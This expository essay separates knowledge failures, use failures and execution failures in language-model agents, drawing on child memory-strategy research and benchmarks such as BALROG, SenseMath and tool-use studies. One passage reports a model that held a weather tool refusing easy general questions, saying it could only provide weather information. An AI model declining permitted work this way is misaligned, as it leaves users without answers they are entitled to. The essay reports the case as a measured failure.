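# Telling apart not knowing a good policy from failing to carry it out in language models

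## Three failures that can produce the same score

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can use this ability to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, runs it in a loop. The harness shows the model a situation, carries out the action the model writes, shows it the result, and repeats this until the task ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a model plus a harness.

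A failed task alone gives little idea of why the agent failed. To sort out the causes, we need the notion of a policy, or strategy, which is a rule or method that fixes what to do in each situation of a task. "Take the cheapest direct flight" is a policy for booking travel. The technical literature uses the word more strictly. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a policy as a function from an agent's history (everything it has observed, done and received as reward) to a probability for each possible next action. On that definition, whatever the agent does is its policy, so it can't have a policy and fail to use it. In the looser, everyday sense, someone can know how to do long division and still guess. A model has a policy in this looser sense, and the policy is called available, if an experimenter can draw it out by asking, by prompting,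 by reading the model's internal activations or by a little training.

Three things can now go wrong. In a *knowledge failure* the model does not have a good policy for the task. In a *use failure* it has a good policy but does not choose it when acting. In an *execution failure* it chooses the good policy and makes errors in carrying it out. (Psychologists have a related term, utilization deficiency, for children who take up a suitable strategy unprompted and gain little or nothing from it.)

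These failures can look alike from outside, as an office task shows. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents process a company's equipment requests so that every department ended up within its budget. In a simplified version with invented figures, a department has a budget of $10,000 and an emergency reserve of $1,000. It wants laptops for $8,000, a projector for $3,000 and chairs for $1,500, in that order of priority. Under company rules, the agent must add the reserve to the budget, then remove the lowest-priority items until the rest fits. The requests total $12,500 and the limit is $11,000, so removing the chairs is enough.

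In a knowledge failure, the agent has never learned that the reserve counts. It compares the requests with $10,000, removes the chairs, finds that the remaining $11,000 is still too much, and removes the projector too. In a use failure, the agent would state the reserve rule if asked, but during the task it still compares the requests with $10,000 and removes both items. A third agent applies the reserve but adds up the requests incorrectly, getting $13,000. Removing the chairs brings its total to $11,500, which is still over the limit, so it also removes the projector. All three agents submit the same wrong list and get the same score.

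The idea that a score may not reflect the ability behind it is much older than language models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) traces it to Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the knowledge underlying a capacity, and performance, the observable behaviour. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite knowing the material because they panic in the exam. Psychologists who study people worry about both possibilities, but according to the same paper, language model researchers almost always worry about the first and hardly ever about the second.

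### Why the cause matters

An agent that never learned the reserve rule needs to be taught it, by putting the rule in its instructions, showing it worked cases, or training it on them. Teaching won't help an agent that can already recite the rule but doesn't follow it. That agent needs a reminder at the right moment, or training that rewards it for acting on the rule. An agent that cannot add needs a calculator, or more computation to check its sums.

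There is some evidence for each of the last two pairings. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that models acted on their knowledge more often after reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever reasoning and actions lead to reward. Prompting has worked less consistently. *MIRROR* (2026) reports that models with better-than-chance knowledge of their own weak subjects failed to act on it in 56.2% of cases in those subjects. Showing them that self-knowledge during the task did not solve the problem. An outside program that made the decision for the model, routing work according to scores measured beforehand, cut the benchmark's failure rate by 76%.

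The standard remedy for execution failures is code. A model can often write a correct algorithm but lose track of the variables when it follows the steps in text, so van Duijn and colleagues recommend running the algorithm in an ordinary interpreter. Code also helps in NetHack, a hard dungeon game. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 made 1.78% progress through the game when it chose every elementary move itself and 4.64% when it could call skills written as code. The cost per game fell from $50 to about $6. However, the skills may also supply some knowledge of how to play, so better execution may not explain the whole gain.

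This is a general difficulty. A remedy that works does not prove the diagnosis that suggested it. Extra computation, for instance, also seems to help with use. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) looked at tasks that all required an outside tool and sorted the results by whether the model judged correctly that it needed one and whether it then called one. In one large Qwen model, cases of right judgement and wrong action exceeded cases of the opposite kind by 42.58 points. In the sister model that reasons at length before answering, the excess was 1.96. (Because the measure subtracts one kind of mismatch from the other, a value near zero could still hide plenty of both.)

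The budget task shows the same thing. A small model got 75.0% right in a plain harness and 98.3% in an adapted one, slightly better than a frontier model's 97.3% and at 8% of the cost. This is a very good practical result, but it doesn't show why the small model did worse in the plain harness, because the adapted one simultaneously added a detailed plan, a shorter list of tools and an automatic block on sending the same message twice. Even the plan could have helped either by teaching the model a policy it didn't know or by reminding it of one it did.

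### Adding help one step at a time

Suppose instead that an experimenter adds the aids in order, each on top of the last. In an invented example, a model solves 40 of 100 tasks of the same type unaided. It solves 62 when the experimenter asks it to state a policy for such tasks and tells it to use that policy, and 70 when the experimenter gives it the correct policy in place of its own. Finally, a program carries out the correct policy on the same tasks and gets 95 right.

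| Help given | Tasks solved | Gain | What the gain suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | | |
| Told to use the policy it can state | 62 | 22 | Lost to non-use |
| Given the correct policy | 70 | 8 | Lost to missing knowledge |
| Code carries out the correct policy | 95 | 25 | Lost to execution |
| (Still unsolved) | | 5 | Unexplained |

On the 22 tasks, the model had a good enough policy of its own and could carry it out, but had not chosen it. Another 8 failures came from a wrong or incomplete policy, since the model solves those tasks once it has a better one. On 25 tasks, the model was given the correct policy and told to follow it but still failed, while a program running the same policy succeeded. The program also failed the last 5, perhaps because the "correct" policy has a gap or the answer key has mistakes.

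Someone who saw only the score of 40 might well decide that this model needed teaching, but teaching would address only 8 of its 60 lost tasks. Another model could also solve 40 tasks unaided, then rise to 43, 85 and 92 with the same three aids. That model lost 42 tasks to missing knowledge and only 3 to non-use, so it does need teaching. The subtraction assumes that each aid removes one cause of failure and leaves the others alone, which is often untrue of real aids.

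### Knowing the situation and knowing what to do about it

So far every agent has seen its situation correctly. Suppose another budget agent reads an out-of-date ledger and concludes that the department has already spent its reserve. It knows the rules, follows them and adds correctly. It too strikes out the chairs and the projector.

This agent was wrong about the state of the world but right about what to do in each state. The reverse also happens. A learner driver can feel the car skidding and have no idea which way to steer. In *STOCKTAKE*, a simulation in which agents manage a company's stock, Deb and Krishnan (2026) call the two halves of the problem *state estimation* and *control*, terms taken from engineering. They argue that an agent that misreads the world needs help with inference, while one that reads it correctly but acts badly needs help in bringing out a better policy.

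They also describe a problem with scoring an agent against a reference policy, a computed policy that experimenters often use as the standard. If the reference uses information hidden from the agent, the agent's shortfall combines the effects of what it could not have known and what it knew but did not act on. A fair reference uses only information the agent has.

But even a perfect separation of state estimation from control does not distinguish the three failures from one another on the control side. The skidding driver has a correct belief but does the wrong thing because they don't know the policy. Likewise, a model that writes "the supplier is failing" and then orders the wrong quantity has shown that it knows the state, but not that it knew the right quantity. Several experiments on language models measure knowledge of the state and report a gap between knowing and doing, when the model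 may not have known what to do.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer division, using a model that has to find its way through a small maze with a key and a locked door. The paper says a bad move may come from a wrong picture of the current state, a preference for the wrong next state, or a failure to act on correct information about both. The second category may not separate not knowing a good policy from failing to carry it out, because the model's preferences are inferred from its moves. A model that does not know it must fetch the key could end up with much the same inferred preferences as one that knows but habitually heads for the door anyway.

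### Where the phrase "knowing-doing gap" comes from

AI researchers usually call these problems the *knowing-doing gap*, a phrase that in AI papers goes back to two late-2024 studies of game playing. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in six game environments without giving them any examples of good play. The hardest was NetHack, which takes people years to master. The NetHack progress score estimates how likely a human player who had got equally far would be to win the game. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%.

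Some models climbed the stairs out of the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game at once, even though they correctly described this consequence when asked in a separate conversation. Models also ate rotten food that they could identify as dangerous, and some died from overeating although the prompt advised against it.

Paglieri and colleagues asked seven models five questions about the game, graded the answers by hand, and compared them with how each model played. The results for the staircase varied between models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B recognised that leaving was a mistake but left anyway. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro also left, but they had answered the question wrongly, so their failure looks like ignorance. Llama 3.1 70B described the consequence at least partly correctly, but didn't conclude that a player should avoid it, and it left too. GPT-4o-mini knew that leaving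 was a mistake and stayed. Only the exits of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B look like clear use failures, though the questionnaire could not show whether these models had recognised during play that they were on the first level.

Those scores are now out of date. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 6.8% on the same benchmark's public leaderboard. The agent in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which had coding tools and a complete, searchable log of its play, reached 25.7% in its best single game and 40.8% in the best of a series of five attempts at the same dungeon. Tools and a log of earlier deaths supply knowledge and also help with execution, so we can't tell from the higher scores which failure has been reduced.

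The other study, *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), came out a month after *BALROG*. It started from the observation that models could discuss chess in expert detail and still play terribly, and it used Gilbert Ryle's term "know-how" for what was missing. The researchers thought the models might have the ability but misunderstand a short prompt, so they filled the prompt with expert demonstrations, up to 512 complete episodes, across six tasks including chess, noughts and crosses and a simple maze. This mostly made little difference, and at chess the models kept losing to the weakest setting of the program Stockfish. Exceptions included o1-mini and o1-preview, which reached expert level at noughts and crosses after 256 demonstrations. As a control, the researchers tested each model on the same episode it had just seen, so that it only had to copy, and every model except o1-mini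 did well.

The control rules out the explanation that the models could not read the demonstrations or write a move in the right format. The chess result may still not show a gap between knowing and doing. Someone can explain forks, pins and the Sicilian Defence without having a method for picking a good move in the position on the board. If the models were in that state, they knew a lot about chess but failed because they did not know a good policy for playing it.

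Schmied and colleagues credit both studies with the idea and define the gap as a model's inability to act on what it knows about a task, or on what it can say about the consequences of its behaviour. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues uses the same name for cases where a model writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes following it, much as people do with long division. The phrase therefore covers both GPT-4o's behaviour on the stairs, which is probably a use failure, and mistakes in long division, which are execution failures. A reminder that might have kept GPT-4o in the dungeon would do little to prevent the arithmetic mistakes.

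## Children who used a memory strategy and remembered no more

Developmental psychologists ran into the same problem in the 1960s, when they tried to explain why young children remember less than older ones. The usual explanation was that young children have less room in memory. Brown and DeLoache (1977), in *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation*, called this a restatement of the data, since any poor result counted as proof of a small memory. The psychologist John Flavell suggested instead that young children might not use the techniques that older children and adults use, such as rehearsal (repeating the items to yourself).

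To test this, Flavell had to measure whether children rehearsed separately from how much they remembered. Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021), in *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, describe how he and two colleagues did it. They tested 60 children, 20 each at about ages 5, 7 and 10. An experimenter pointed to some of seven pictures, one every two seconds, and the child then had to point to the same pictures in the same order, either immediately or after 15 seconds. The child never needed to speak. During the wait, the child wore a "space helmet" with the visor down so that an experimenter who had practised lip-reading could watch the child's mouth unnoticed. The pictures showed things with names that are easy to lip-read, such as a pipe and a flag. Only 2 of the 5-year-olds ever named the pictures, compared with 12 of the 7-year-olds and 17 of the 10-year-olds.

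Older children differ from younger ones in many other ways, so this didn't show that rehearsal helped them. In a 1967 study of 89 children in St Paul, Minnesota, Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell taught children who did not rehearse to do so. Their recall rose, but many of them stopped rehearsing once they were free to choose.

Brown, Bransford and colleagues (1982), in *Learning, Remembering, and Understanding*, describe what psychologists inferred when this kind of training worked. They inferred that rehearsal must matter for the task, because teaching it helped. It must also explain part of the difference between age groups, because teaching it to the younger children narrowed that difference. And the younger children's trouble must have been that they did not rehearse, since rehearsal helped them once they tried it.

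A child has what Flavell called a *production deficiency* if they don't use a suitable strategy unprompted but benefit from it when trained to use it. If the strategy doesn't help even when an adult leads the child to use it, the child has a *mediation deficiency*. Researchers repeatedly found production deficiencies but rarely found mediation deficiencies. Brown and DeLoache attributed this rarity to how few strategies psychologists had studied.

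A production deficiency is the closest thing in this literature to a use failure, but the training experiments leave some doubt about whether the children lacked knowledge. A child who rehearses only after a lesson may have learned the strategy in that lesson. The children who stopped rehearsing afterwards are a clearer case, because they had already shown that they could do it. But they may not have known that rehearsal works, and so had little reason to keep it up. Brown and colleagues call most of the early training "blind", meaning that experimenters told children what to do without explaining why or even that it helped. Brown and DeLoache add that the standard experiment did not show what the children who didn't rehearse were doing instead.

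Flavell's result partly held up when Elliott and colleagues repeated the 1966 study in 17 laboratories with 977 children. Naming again became more common between ages 5 and 7, and 5- and 6-year-olds who named the pictures remembered longer sequences than those who didn't. However, 76% of the 5-year-olds named pictures at least sometimes, compared with 10% in the original. The new sessions had more trials, which gave children more chances to speak, and more of today's children have been to preschool.

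The replication also shows that asking young children how they remembered something often doesn't reveal the strategy they used. Observers saw or heard 151 of the 5-year-olds naming pictures and also recorded how they said they had remembered them. In 111 cases, the answer didn't clearly mention using words or names. Among the 10-year-olds, this was true of only 21 out of 195.

### Students who recognise good strategies and skip them

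Adults also report leaving good strategies unused. In *Knowledge vs. Action*, Foerst, Klug and colleagues (2017) asked 408 students at the University of Vienna to imagine one of four situations, such as preparing for an exam or sitting through a boring lecture. For each strategy on a list, the students said whether it would help and whether they used it. On average, they recognised 88% to 96% of the helpful strategies, depending on the situation, but said they did not use 23% to 35% of those they recognised.

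The first pair of figures probably overstates how much the students knew. Someone who called every strategy helpful would have recognised all the helpful ones, and the students did tend to call strategies helpful, since they spotted only 61% to 74% of the harmful ones. The figures for use depend on the students' honesty and memory.

Foerst and colleagues also asked why students skipped strategies they thought were good. The most common reason was lack of time, with 628 mentions. Students also said that they couldn't use the strategy effectively (239), that it wouldn't help in that situation (229), or that it was too much work (190). Some of these students may have been right to skip them. A method that produces deep understanding may not be worth the hours if the exam is multiple choice and only tests recognition. Skipping a good strategy is only a mistake if the benefit would have justified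 the time and effort, and the questionnaire did not measure the benefit.

### Sorting without remembering more

In several experiments in the 1980s, some preschool children used a sensible strategy without being prompted, but it helped them little or not at all. The psychologist Patricia Miller named this a *utilization deficiency* in 1990. Her definition also includes children who benefit less from a strategy than an older child would, or who even do worse when they use it. Miller saw the deficiency as a phase between not using a strategy and using it well.

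Bjorklund, Schneider and colleagues (1994), in *Training and Extension of a Memory Strategy*, found a similar pattern in older children who had recently had a short lesson. They gave 143 nine- and ten-year-olds 18 picture cards, six from each of three categories, such as tools, birds and musical instruments. The children had two minutes to do whatever they liked with the cards to help them remember. The experimenter then covered the cards, gave the children unrelated puzzles for about 30 seconds, and asked them to recall as many items as they could. Sorting the cards by category is a good strategy, and the experimenter can score it from the arrangement on the table without knowing what the child will remember.

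Each child did this four times, with a different list of cards each time. Before the second list, 70 of the children had a lesson in sorting and the other 73 did not. In the lesson, the experimenter explained why sorting helps and corrected the children while they practised on nine cards. The third list followed in the same session and the fourth came a week later, both without a reminder.

| List | Sorting, taught | Recall, taught | Sorting, untaught | Recall, untaught |
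|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before the lesson) | 0.17 | 9.58 | 0.18 | 9.03 |
| 2 (just after it) | 0.86 | 12.11 | 0.25 | 10.23 |
| 3 (same session) | 0.85 | 10.67 | 0.31 | 9.52 |
| 4 (a week later) | 0.87 | 9.64 | 0.37 | 9.23 |

A sorting score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Recall is out of 18. A week after the lesson, the taught children still sorted very well, but they remembered no more than they had before it, and not significantly more than the untaught children. They also still tended to recall items from the same category together (clustering), so they had not just sorted the cards and forgotten about the categories.

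Easy material explains some of the peak on the second list. Half the children had very typical category members on that list, such as apple, shirt and chair, while the others had less typical ones, such as coconut, vest and stereo. Taught children improved by 3.92 words with the typical items and by 0.97 with the others. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between the first and last lists, because both used moderately typical items and the experimenters rotated the lists among the children.

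Bjorklund and colleagues then counted each child as having a utilization deficiency if the child sorted much better than on the first list but did not recall at least two more words. Of the taught children, 37% had the deficiency on the third list and 49% on the fourth. These percentages are rough, because each child had only one list at each stage. If sorting helps a child recall two or three more words on average, the child will still sometimes gain only one and so meet the definition of deficient.

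### Why a suitable strategy may not help

Bjorklund and colleagues think the main cause was the effort of using the strategy. Deciding that an apple and a peach belong together is easy. When the items are less typical, or when nobody has just told the child to sort, the strategy takes more attention and leaves less for memorising. The large difference between typical and less typical items fits this explanation, but the experiment did not measure effort directly.

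The researchers suggest that the children kept up the tiring strategy because they hadn't noticed it wasn't helping, or because they assumed that doing something was better than doing nothing. Persisting could even help them later, if practice makes sorting easier.

In *What causes a memory strategy utilization deficiency?*, Miller, Seier and colleagues (1994) found evidence for two other causes. In their first study, 83 kindergartners and first-graders had to remember where 6 of 12 objects were, for example the animals but not the household objects. The most efficient strategy was to look only at those 6. When the task was part of a story about a familiar situation, children who looked more selectively also remembered more. Without the story, looking selectively did not predict recall. The researchers concluded that some children get little from the strategy because they don't connect the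 task with what they know about everyday events.

In two further studies, experimenters told children who already looked at the right objects to name them too, and their recall improved. The children seem to have needed this second step to fix the objects in memory. They had a utilization deficiency for selective looking. They also had a production deficiency for naming, because they could name the objects and benefited from it, but only did so when told to. Some strategies that appear not to work may help only when combined with another.

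A strategy can also stop helping when the task changes. Clerc and Miller (2013), in *utilization deficiencies and transfer of strategies in preschoolers*, gave 4- and 5-year-olds a similar selective memory task, followed by two tasks that looked different but had the same underlying logic. The children carried the strategy over to the new tasks, yet their recall fell. This happened both to children who had used the strategy from the start and to those who had needed a prompt. By varying the order of the tasks, the experimenters showed that the new ones were not simply harder, and another experiment ruled out boredom and fatigue. Their suggestion is that the children were unsure whether and how the strategy applied, and that monitoring themselves took up attention they needed for remembering. In a later review, Clerc, Miller and Cosnefroy (2014), in *Young children's transfer of strategies*,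 distinguish transferring a strategy from transferring its effectiveness. (A language model, too, can use an arithmetic shortcut without gaining from it.)

### Whether psychologists needed a third deficiency

Waters (2000), in *Memory Strategy Development*, argued that the new term's definition blurred distinctions that psychologists had already drawn with "mediation" and "production". She also thought the term drew attention away from other ways of using a strategy inefficiently. And she objected to the idea that children follow a single path from no benefit to skilled use, because their development varies much more than that.

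Miller's term overlaps with the older ones. In 1977 Brown and DeLoache defined a mediation deficiency as producing a strategy "either spontaneously or under instruction" without doing any better. By that definition, a child who sorts unprompted and gains nothing has a mediation deficiency. Miller's term is needed only for a child who gains a little, but less than an older child would. Usage is still inconsistent. Foerst and colleagues link "mediation deficiency" to students who can't identify a suitable strategy, which is a knowledge failure.

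In a reply, *How Best to Utilize a Deficiency*, Miller (2000) emphasised how spontaneously the child produces the strategy. This seems worth knowing because a child who sorts on an adult's instruction may not understand what the sorting is for, which could be why it doesn't help. A child who thought of sorting has at least seen that the task calls for it, so effort or a missing second step becomes a more likely explanation for remembering no more. But spontaneity is a matter of degree. The taught children in the card experiment sorted without a prompt on the last two lists, after an adult had shown them how, and Bjorklund and colleagues call their strategy "quasi-spontaneous".

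A utilization deficiency also isn't just an execution failure. On the last two lists, at least 71% of the children in every taught group sorted the cards without error. If they did something wrong, it was in a part of the task that the experimenters couldn't see.

### Measuring use and benefit separately

These experiments suggest a design for testing any learner whose strategy an observer can detect. The experimenter first runs several trials without advice, scoring use of the strategy separately from the result. The experimenter then tells the learner to use the strategy on a random selection of later trials, and finally runs more trials without the instruction, some of them on new material. A learner who seldom uses the strategy without being told to, but does much better when told, has a production deficiency. If the learner uses it often and still does no better than without it, the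 problem is a utilization deficiency.

The random selection matters because learners who choose a strategy may differ from those who don't. On the last list of the card experiment, the children who sorted perfectly recalled more than 10 words on average, while the taught group as a whole recalled 9.64. Sorting may have helped some of them, or children with better memories may have been more likely to sort perfectly.

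If learners already use a strategy every time, telling them to use it won't show whether it helps, so the experimenter has to stop them from using it. Brown and colleagues report that older students who could not rehearse remembered about as much as younger or slower learners, which suggests that rehearsal had been helping them. If their recall had stayed the same, rehearsal would have been doing nothing. However, whatever stops someone from rehearsing may also distract them.

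This takes many trials, because recall on a single list is noisy and the benefit of a strategy can change over time. The taught children gained from sorting on the day of the lesson but not a week later. If Miller is right that a utilization deficiency is a passing phase, the benefit should return as the strategy becomes easier to use, but four lists were too few to test this.

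## Arithmetic shortcuts that models can use but seldom choose

A model's written working shows its method, much as sorted cards show a child's. Arithmetic is therefore a good subject for trying the psychologists' design on language models. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried it with multiple-choice problems that have a shortcut.

One multiple-choice problem is 98 × 34, with the options 3322, 3342, 3332 and 3352. The slow way is to split 34 into 30 and 4, work out 98 × 30 = 2,940 and 98 × 4 = 392, and add them to get 3,332. The shortcut is to treat 98 as 100 − 2, work out 100 × 34 = 3,400 and 2 × 34 = 68, and subtract to get 3,332.

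The benchmark covers eight kinds of shortcut, with numbers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 digits. Each problem with a good shortcut has a matched control with the same wording and numbers of similar length, but no such shortcut. For example, the control for 98 × 34 is 47 × 40.

Five models answered under three prompts. The ordinary prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The encouraging prompt asked for brief reasoning with "only easy calculations", number sense and estimation, but didn't name any particular shortcut. The forbidding prompt asked for every computation digit by digit, with no estimation, rounding or shortcuts. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the five models, also judged which responses used a shortcut.

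On four-digit problems with a good shortcut, the models used one in 20–39% of responses under the ordinary prompt, 68–86% under the encouraging prompt, and at most 9% under the forbidding prompt. A person who checked 100 responses counted more shortcuts than the judge, but found a similar rise, from 40% under the ordinary prompt to 88% under the encouraging one.

Psychologists who study arithmetic use a similar design called the choice/no-choice method, which *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* credits to Siegler and Lemaire. People solve some problems however they like and must use a given strategy on others. *Age-Related Differences of Individuals' Arithmetic Strategy Utilization* recommends the method for getting unbiased estimates of how well each strategy works. When people choose freely, they may save a strategy for the problems it suits, which makes it look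 better than it is. The encouraging prompt is less strict because a model can ignore it, and models often ignore instructions about how to reason. In *ReasonIF* (2025), all the open reasoning models followed requests about the language, format or length of their reasoning less than 25% of the time. So it was important to measure use of the shortcut separately from accuracy.

### Using the shortcut and gaining from it

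The next table covers only problems with a good shortcut. Its first two columns of figures show shortcut use on four-digit problems. The others show each model's accuracy gain, in percentage points, when the prompt changed from ordinary to encouraging.

| Model | Use, ordinary | Use, encouraged | Gain, 2 digits | Gain, 4 digits | Gain, 8 digits | Gain, 16 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 77% | +4 | +6 | +7 | +3 |
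| GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 68% | +1 | +8 | +15 | +12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 39% | 86% | 0 | +5 | +17 | +12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 86% | +1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 78% | −8 | −7 | −5 | +4 |

The last two models are small, with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used shortcuts as readily as the others but gained little or nothing. This resembles a utilization deficiency, but the older term "mediation deficiency" fits better because the models were following an instruction.

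The three larger models seem to show production deficiency, since they seldom used shortcuts unprompted and did better when encouraged. Results on the control problems make this less certain. At eight digits, GPT-4.1-mini gained 15 points on problems with a shortcut and 18 on controls, so the prompt must have helped it in some other way, perhaps by keeping its answers short, since the researchers cut responses off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Qwen3-30B is a better example of production deficiency because at eight digits it gained 17 points on problems with a shortcut and only 5 on controls, although at 16 digits the two gains were about equal.

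The controls also show a difference between the two small models. On four-digit problems, Llama-3.1-8B lost 7 points where there was a shortcut and 3 where there wasn't, so the shortcut doesn't seem to have helped it. Qwen3-8B lost 2 points with a shortcut and 12 without. Perhaps the encouraging prompt made its work hastier on all the problems, and the shortcut made up for most of the damage. Or perhaps the prompt did harm only where no shortcut applied, in which case the shortcut didn't help. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the prompt changed both the length of the reasoning and the method.

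### Knowing when a shortcut applies

A good policy for shortcuts includes when not to use them. The models encouraged to use shortcuts used them about as often on controls as on problems with a good shortcut. Qwen3-8B used them in 86% of responses to four-digit problems with a good shortcut and 88% of responses to controls.

Zhuang and colleagues also asked the models whether mental arithmetic or a clever observation would make each problem significantly faster to solve. GPT-4o-mini answered yes every time, and even the most discriminating model rejected only 21% of the controls. This looks like a knowledge failure, though some of the yes answers are defensible, since a problem like 47 × 40 is easy to do in your head.

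The models were more selective when the prompt did not encourage shortcuts. On four-digit problems under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1-mini used shortcuts in 20% of responses to problems with a good shortcut and 1% of responses to control problems. Under the encouraging prompt, the figures were 68% and 70%. Its default behaviour therefore reflected some knowledge of when shortcuts work, which the encouraging prompt overrode.

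Training Qwen3-8B on 500 problems to prefer shortcut solutions to long ones raised its shortcut use on new problems only from 10.0% to 11.5% under the ordinary prompt. Without this training, switching the model to the prompt that encourages shortcuts raised its shortcut use to 36.5%.

### Taking away the alternative

Another way to find out whether a model has a strategy is to remove the option it uses instead. *LLM within MCP Matters* (Cho, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 24 models and a service that looks up Korean laws. (MCP is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.) To fetch a law, a model needs the law's identification number, which it normally gets from a search tool. But the service's instructions include a table of the 20 most requested laws and their numbers, such as 001706 for the Civil Act, so a model that needs one of these laws can skip the search.

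With the search tool present, models fetched the law with the right number as their first action in anywhere from 0% to 100% of trials, and nine models did so in less than 15%. With the search tool removed, 23 of the 24 models did so in at least 98% of trials. GPT-5 went from 1% to 100%. The exception was GPT-4.1-nano, which reached only 54% and so seems to have had real trouble matching requests to the table.

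Removing an option is a good test of availability because it teaches the model nothing. The request and the table stay the same, so a model that finds the number once the search tool is gone could probably have found it before. Cho and colleagues caution that the removal also leaves the model with fewer actions to choose from, so they treat the result as evidence of ability and not as a pure measure of preference. Without the search tool, the obvious next step is to fetch the law, which requires a number, so the model turns to the table. A model might be able to read the table without having a policy of checking it before searching.

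In another condition, the instructions gave the models that policy outright, requiring them to use the numbers in the table and forbidding them to search for those laws. Gemini 3 Flash still used the table first in only 10% of trials, and GPT-5.2 fell from 5% to 0%. Without the search tool, both reached 100%. They had been given the right policy and could carry it out, so this looks like a use failure. When a worked example replaced the order, GPT-5.2 used the table first in 100% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash in only 4%.

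Tools can also stop models from giving answers they know. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, with and without a tool on the same subject that couldn't help answer them. Accuracy fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could name the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials.

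Adding an instruction that tools do not limit what the model may answer raised Flash-Lite to 64.4%. The comparison shows that the models knew the answers. Some may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do, which would be a mistake about the situation rather than about the right policy for it. Two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost almost nothing.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, removed options partway through a task. Agents could take up to eight actions to answer a question, and in some runs their search tool returned only irrelevant text. The agents judged 97–100% of those results useless, but most kept searching. In one condition, once an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness allowed it only to give a final answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered 114 correctly. When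 it was free to continue, it stopped to answer at that point on only one question.

So Haiku had many of the answers available. It is less clear whether it had a policy for when to stop, because the harness supplied the stopping rule. When the same rule was in the prompt, agents followed it partly or not at all.

### Good strategies for one solver may not suit another

All these tests require the experimenter to know which strategy is good. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that which strategies are good depends on the model. They collected 4,895 difficult maths problems, each with one solution written by a person and one by a model, and extracted general strategies from both, such as setting up coordinates or looking for similar triangles. They then gave two small models one strategy at a time as a hint.

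They call a strategy executable if supplying it makes the model more likely to solve the problem. To rank strategies, they use the probability of success with the hint:

U(s | x; m, π) = P(success | x, s, m, π)

The measure is the probability that model m solves problem x when given strategy s as a hint, under prompt and sampling settings π. It is usually estimated from three attempts as (1 + successes) / (2 + attempts), so two successes give 3/5, or 0.6. A high estimate alone doesn't show that the hint helped, since a model may score highly on an easy problem with any hint or none.

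The most common strategies in correct solutions were not always the ones that worked best as hints. This mismatch was smaller in stronger models but still present in GPT-5.1. Hints to set up coordinates often worked better when they came from a model's solution, while hints to look for similar triangles worked better when they came from a person's.

Choosing hints by their estimated executability helped. On the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, Qwen3-8B solved 67.3% of problems unaided, 70.7% with hints from human solutions only, and 74.0% with hints that Liang and colleagues' system chose from both sources. The full gain is about two of the competition's 30 problems, and it doesn't show whether the model lacked the strategies or had learned them but didn't produce them without a hint.

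Models can also change strategy without doing much better. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, gave models puzzles about who is lying and told them which of four strategies to use. Microsoft's Phi-4 built a chain of deductions in 12% of responses without instructions and in 61% when told to. It made an assumption and traced the consequences in 88% without instructions and 99% when told to. Yet it solved 47.2% of the puzzles without instructions and between 45.1% and 49.0% with each of the four strategies.

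The researchers argue that the real gain would come from choosing the right strategy for each puzzle, because at least one of the four prompts led Phi-4 to the right answer 82.9% of the time. But four attempts have a better chance than one even if the strategy makes no difference. If each attempt had an independent 47% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same puzzle aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower. To test whether the choice of strategy matters, the experiment would need to compare one attempt with each of four strategies to four attempts with a single strategy.

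### Is an unused shortcut a mistake?

A model may lose very little by using the slow method when that method is reliable. Qwen3-30B got 100% of the two-digit shortcut problems right under both the ordinary and the encouraging prompt, so the shortcut could only have reduced how much it wrote.

GPT-4o-mini did best on four-digit problems when the prompt forbade shortcuts. On problems with a good shortcut, it scored 78% under the ordinary prompt, 84.5% when encouraged to use shortcuts and 90.5% when forbidden to. On control problems, it scored 87.2% with shortcuts forbidden and 63.0% with them encouraged. If this model had a production deficiency, it was mainly a failure to do careful arithmetic unprompted. With longer numbers, the advantage can reverse. On eight-digit shortcut problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 60% when it had to work digit by digit and 95% when encouraged to use shortcuts, though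 the limit on response length may have contributed to the gap.

Avoiding a shortcut also makes sense when a model can't tell where it applies. On an equal mix of four-digit shortcut problems and controls, the prompt encouraging shortcuts would have lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 7 points. Using shortcuts rarely was probably the better policy for that mix, whether or not the model could have known this.

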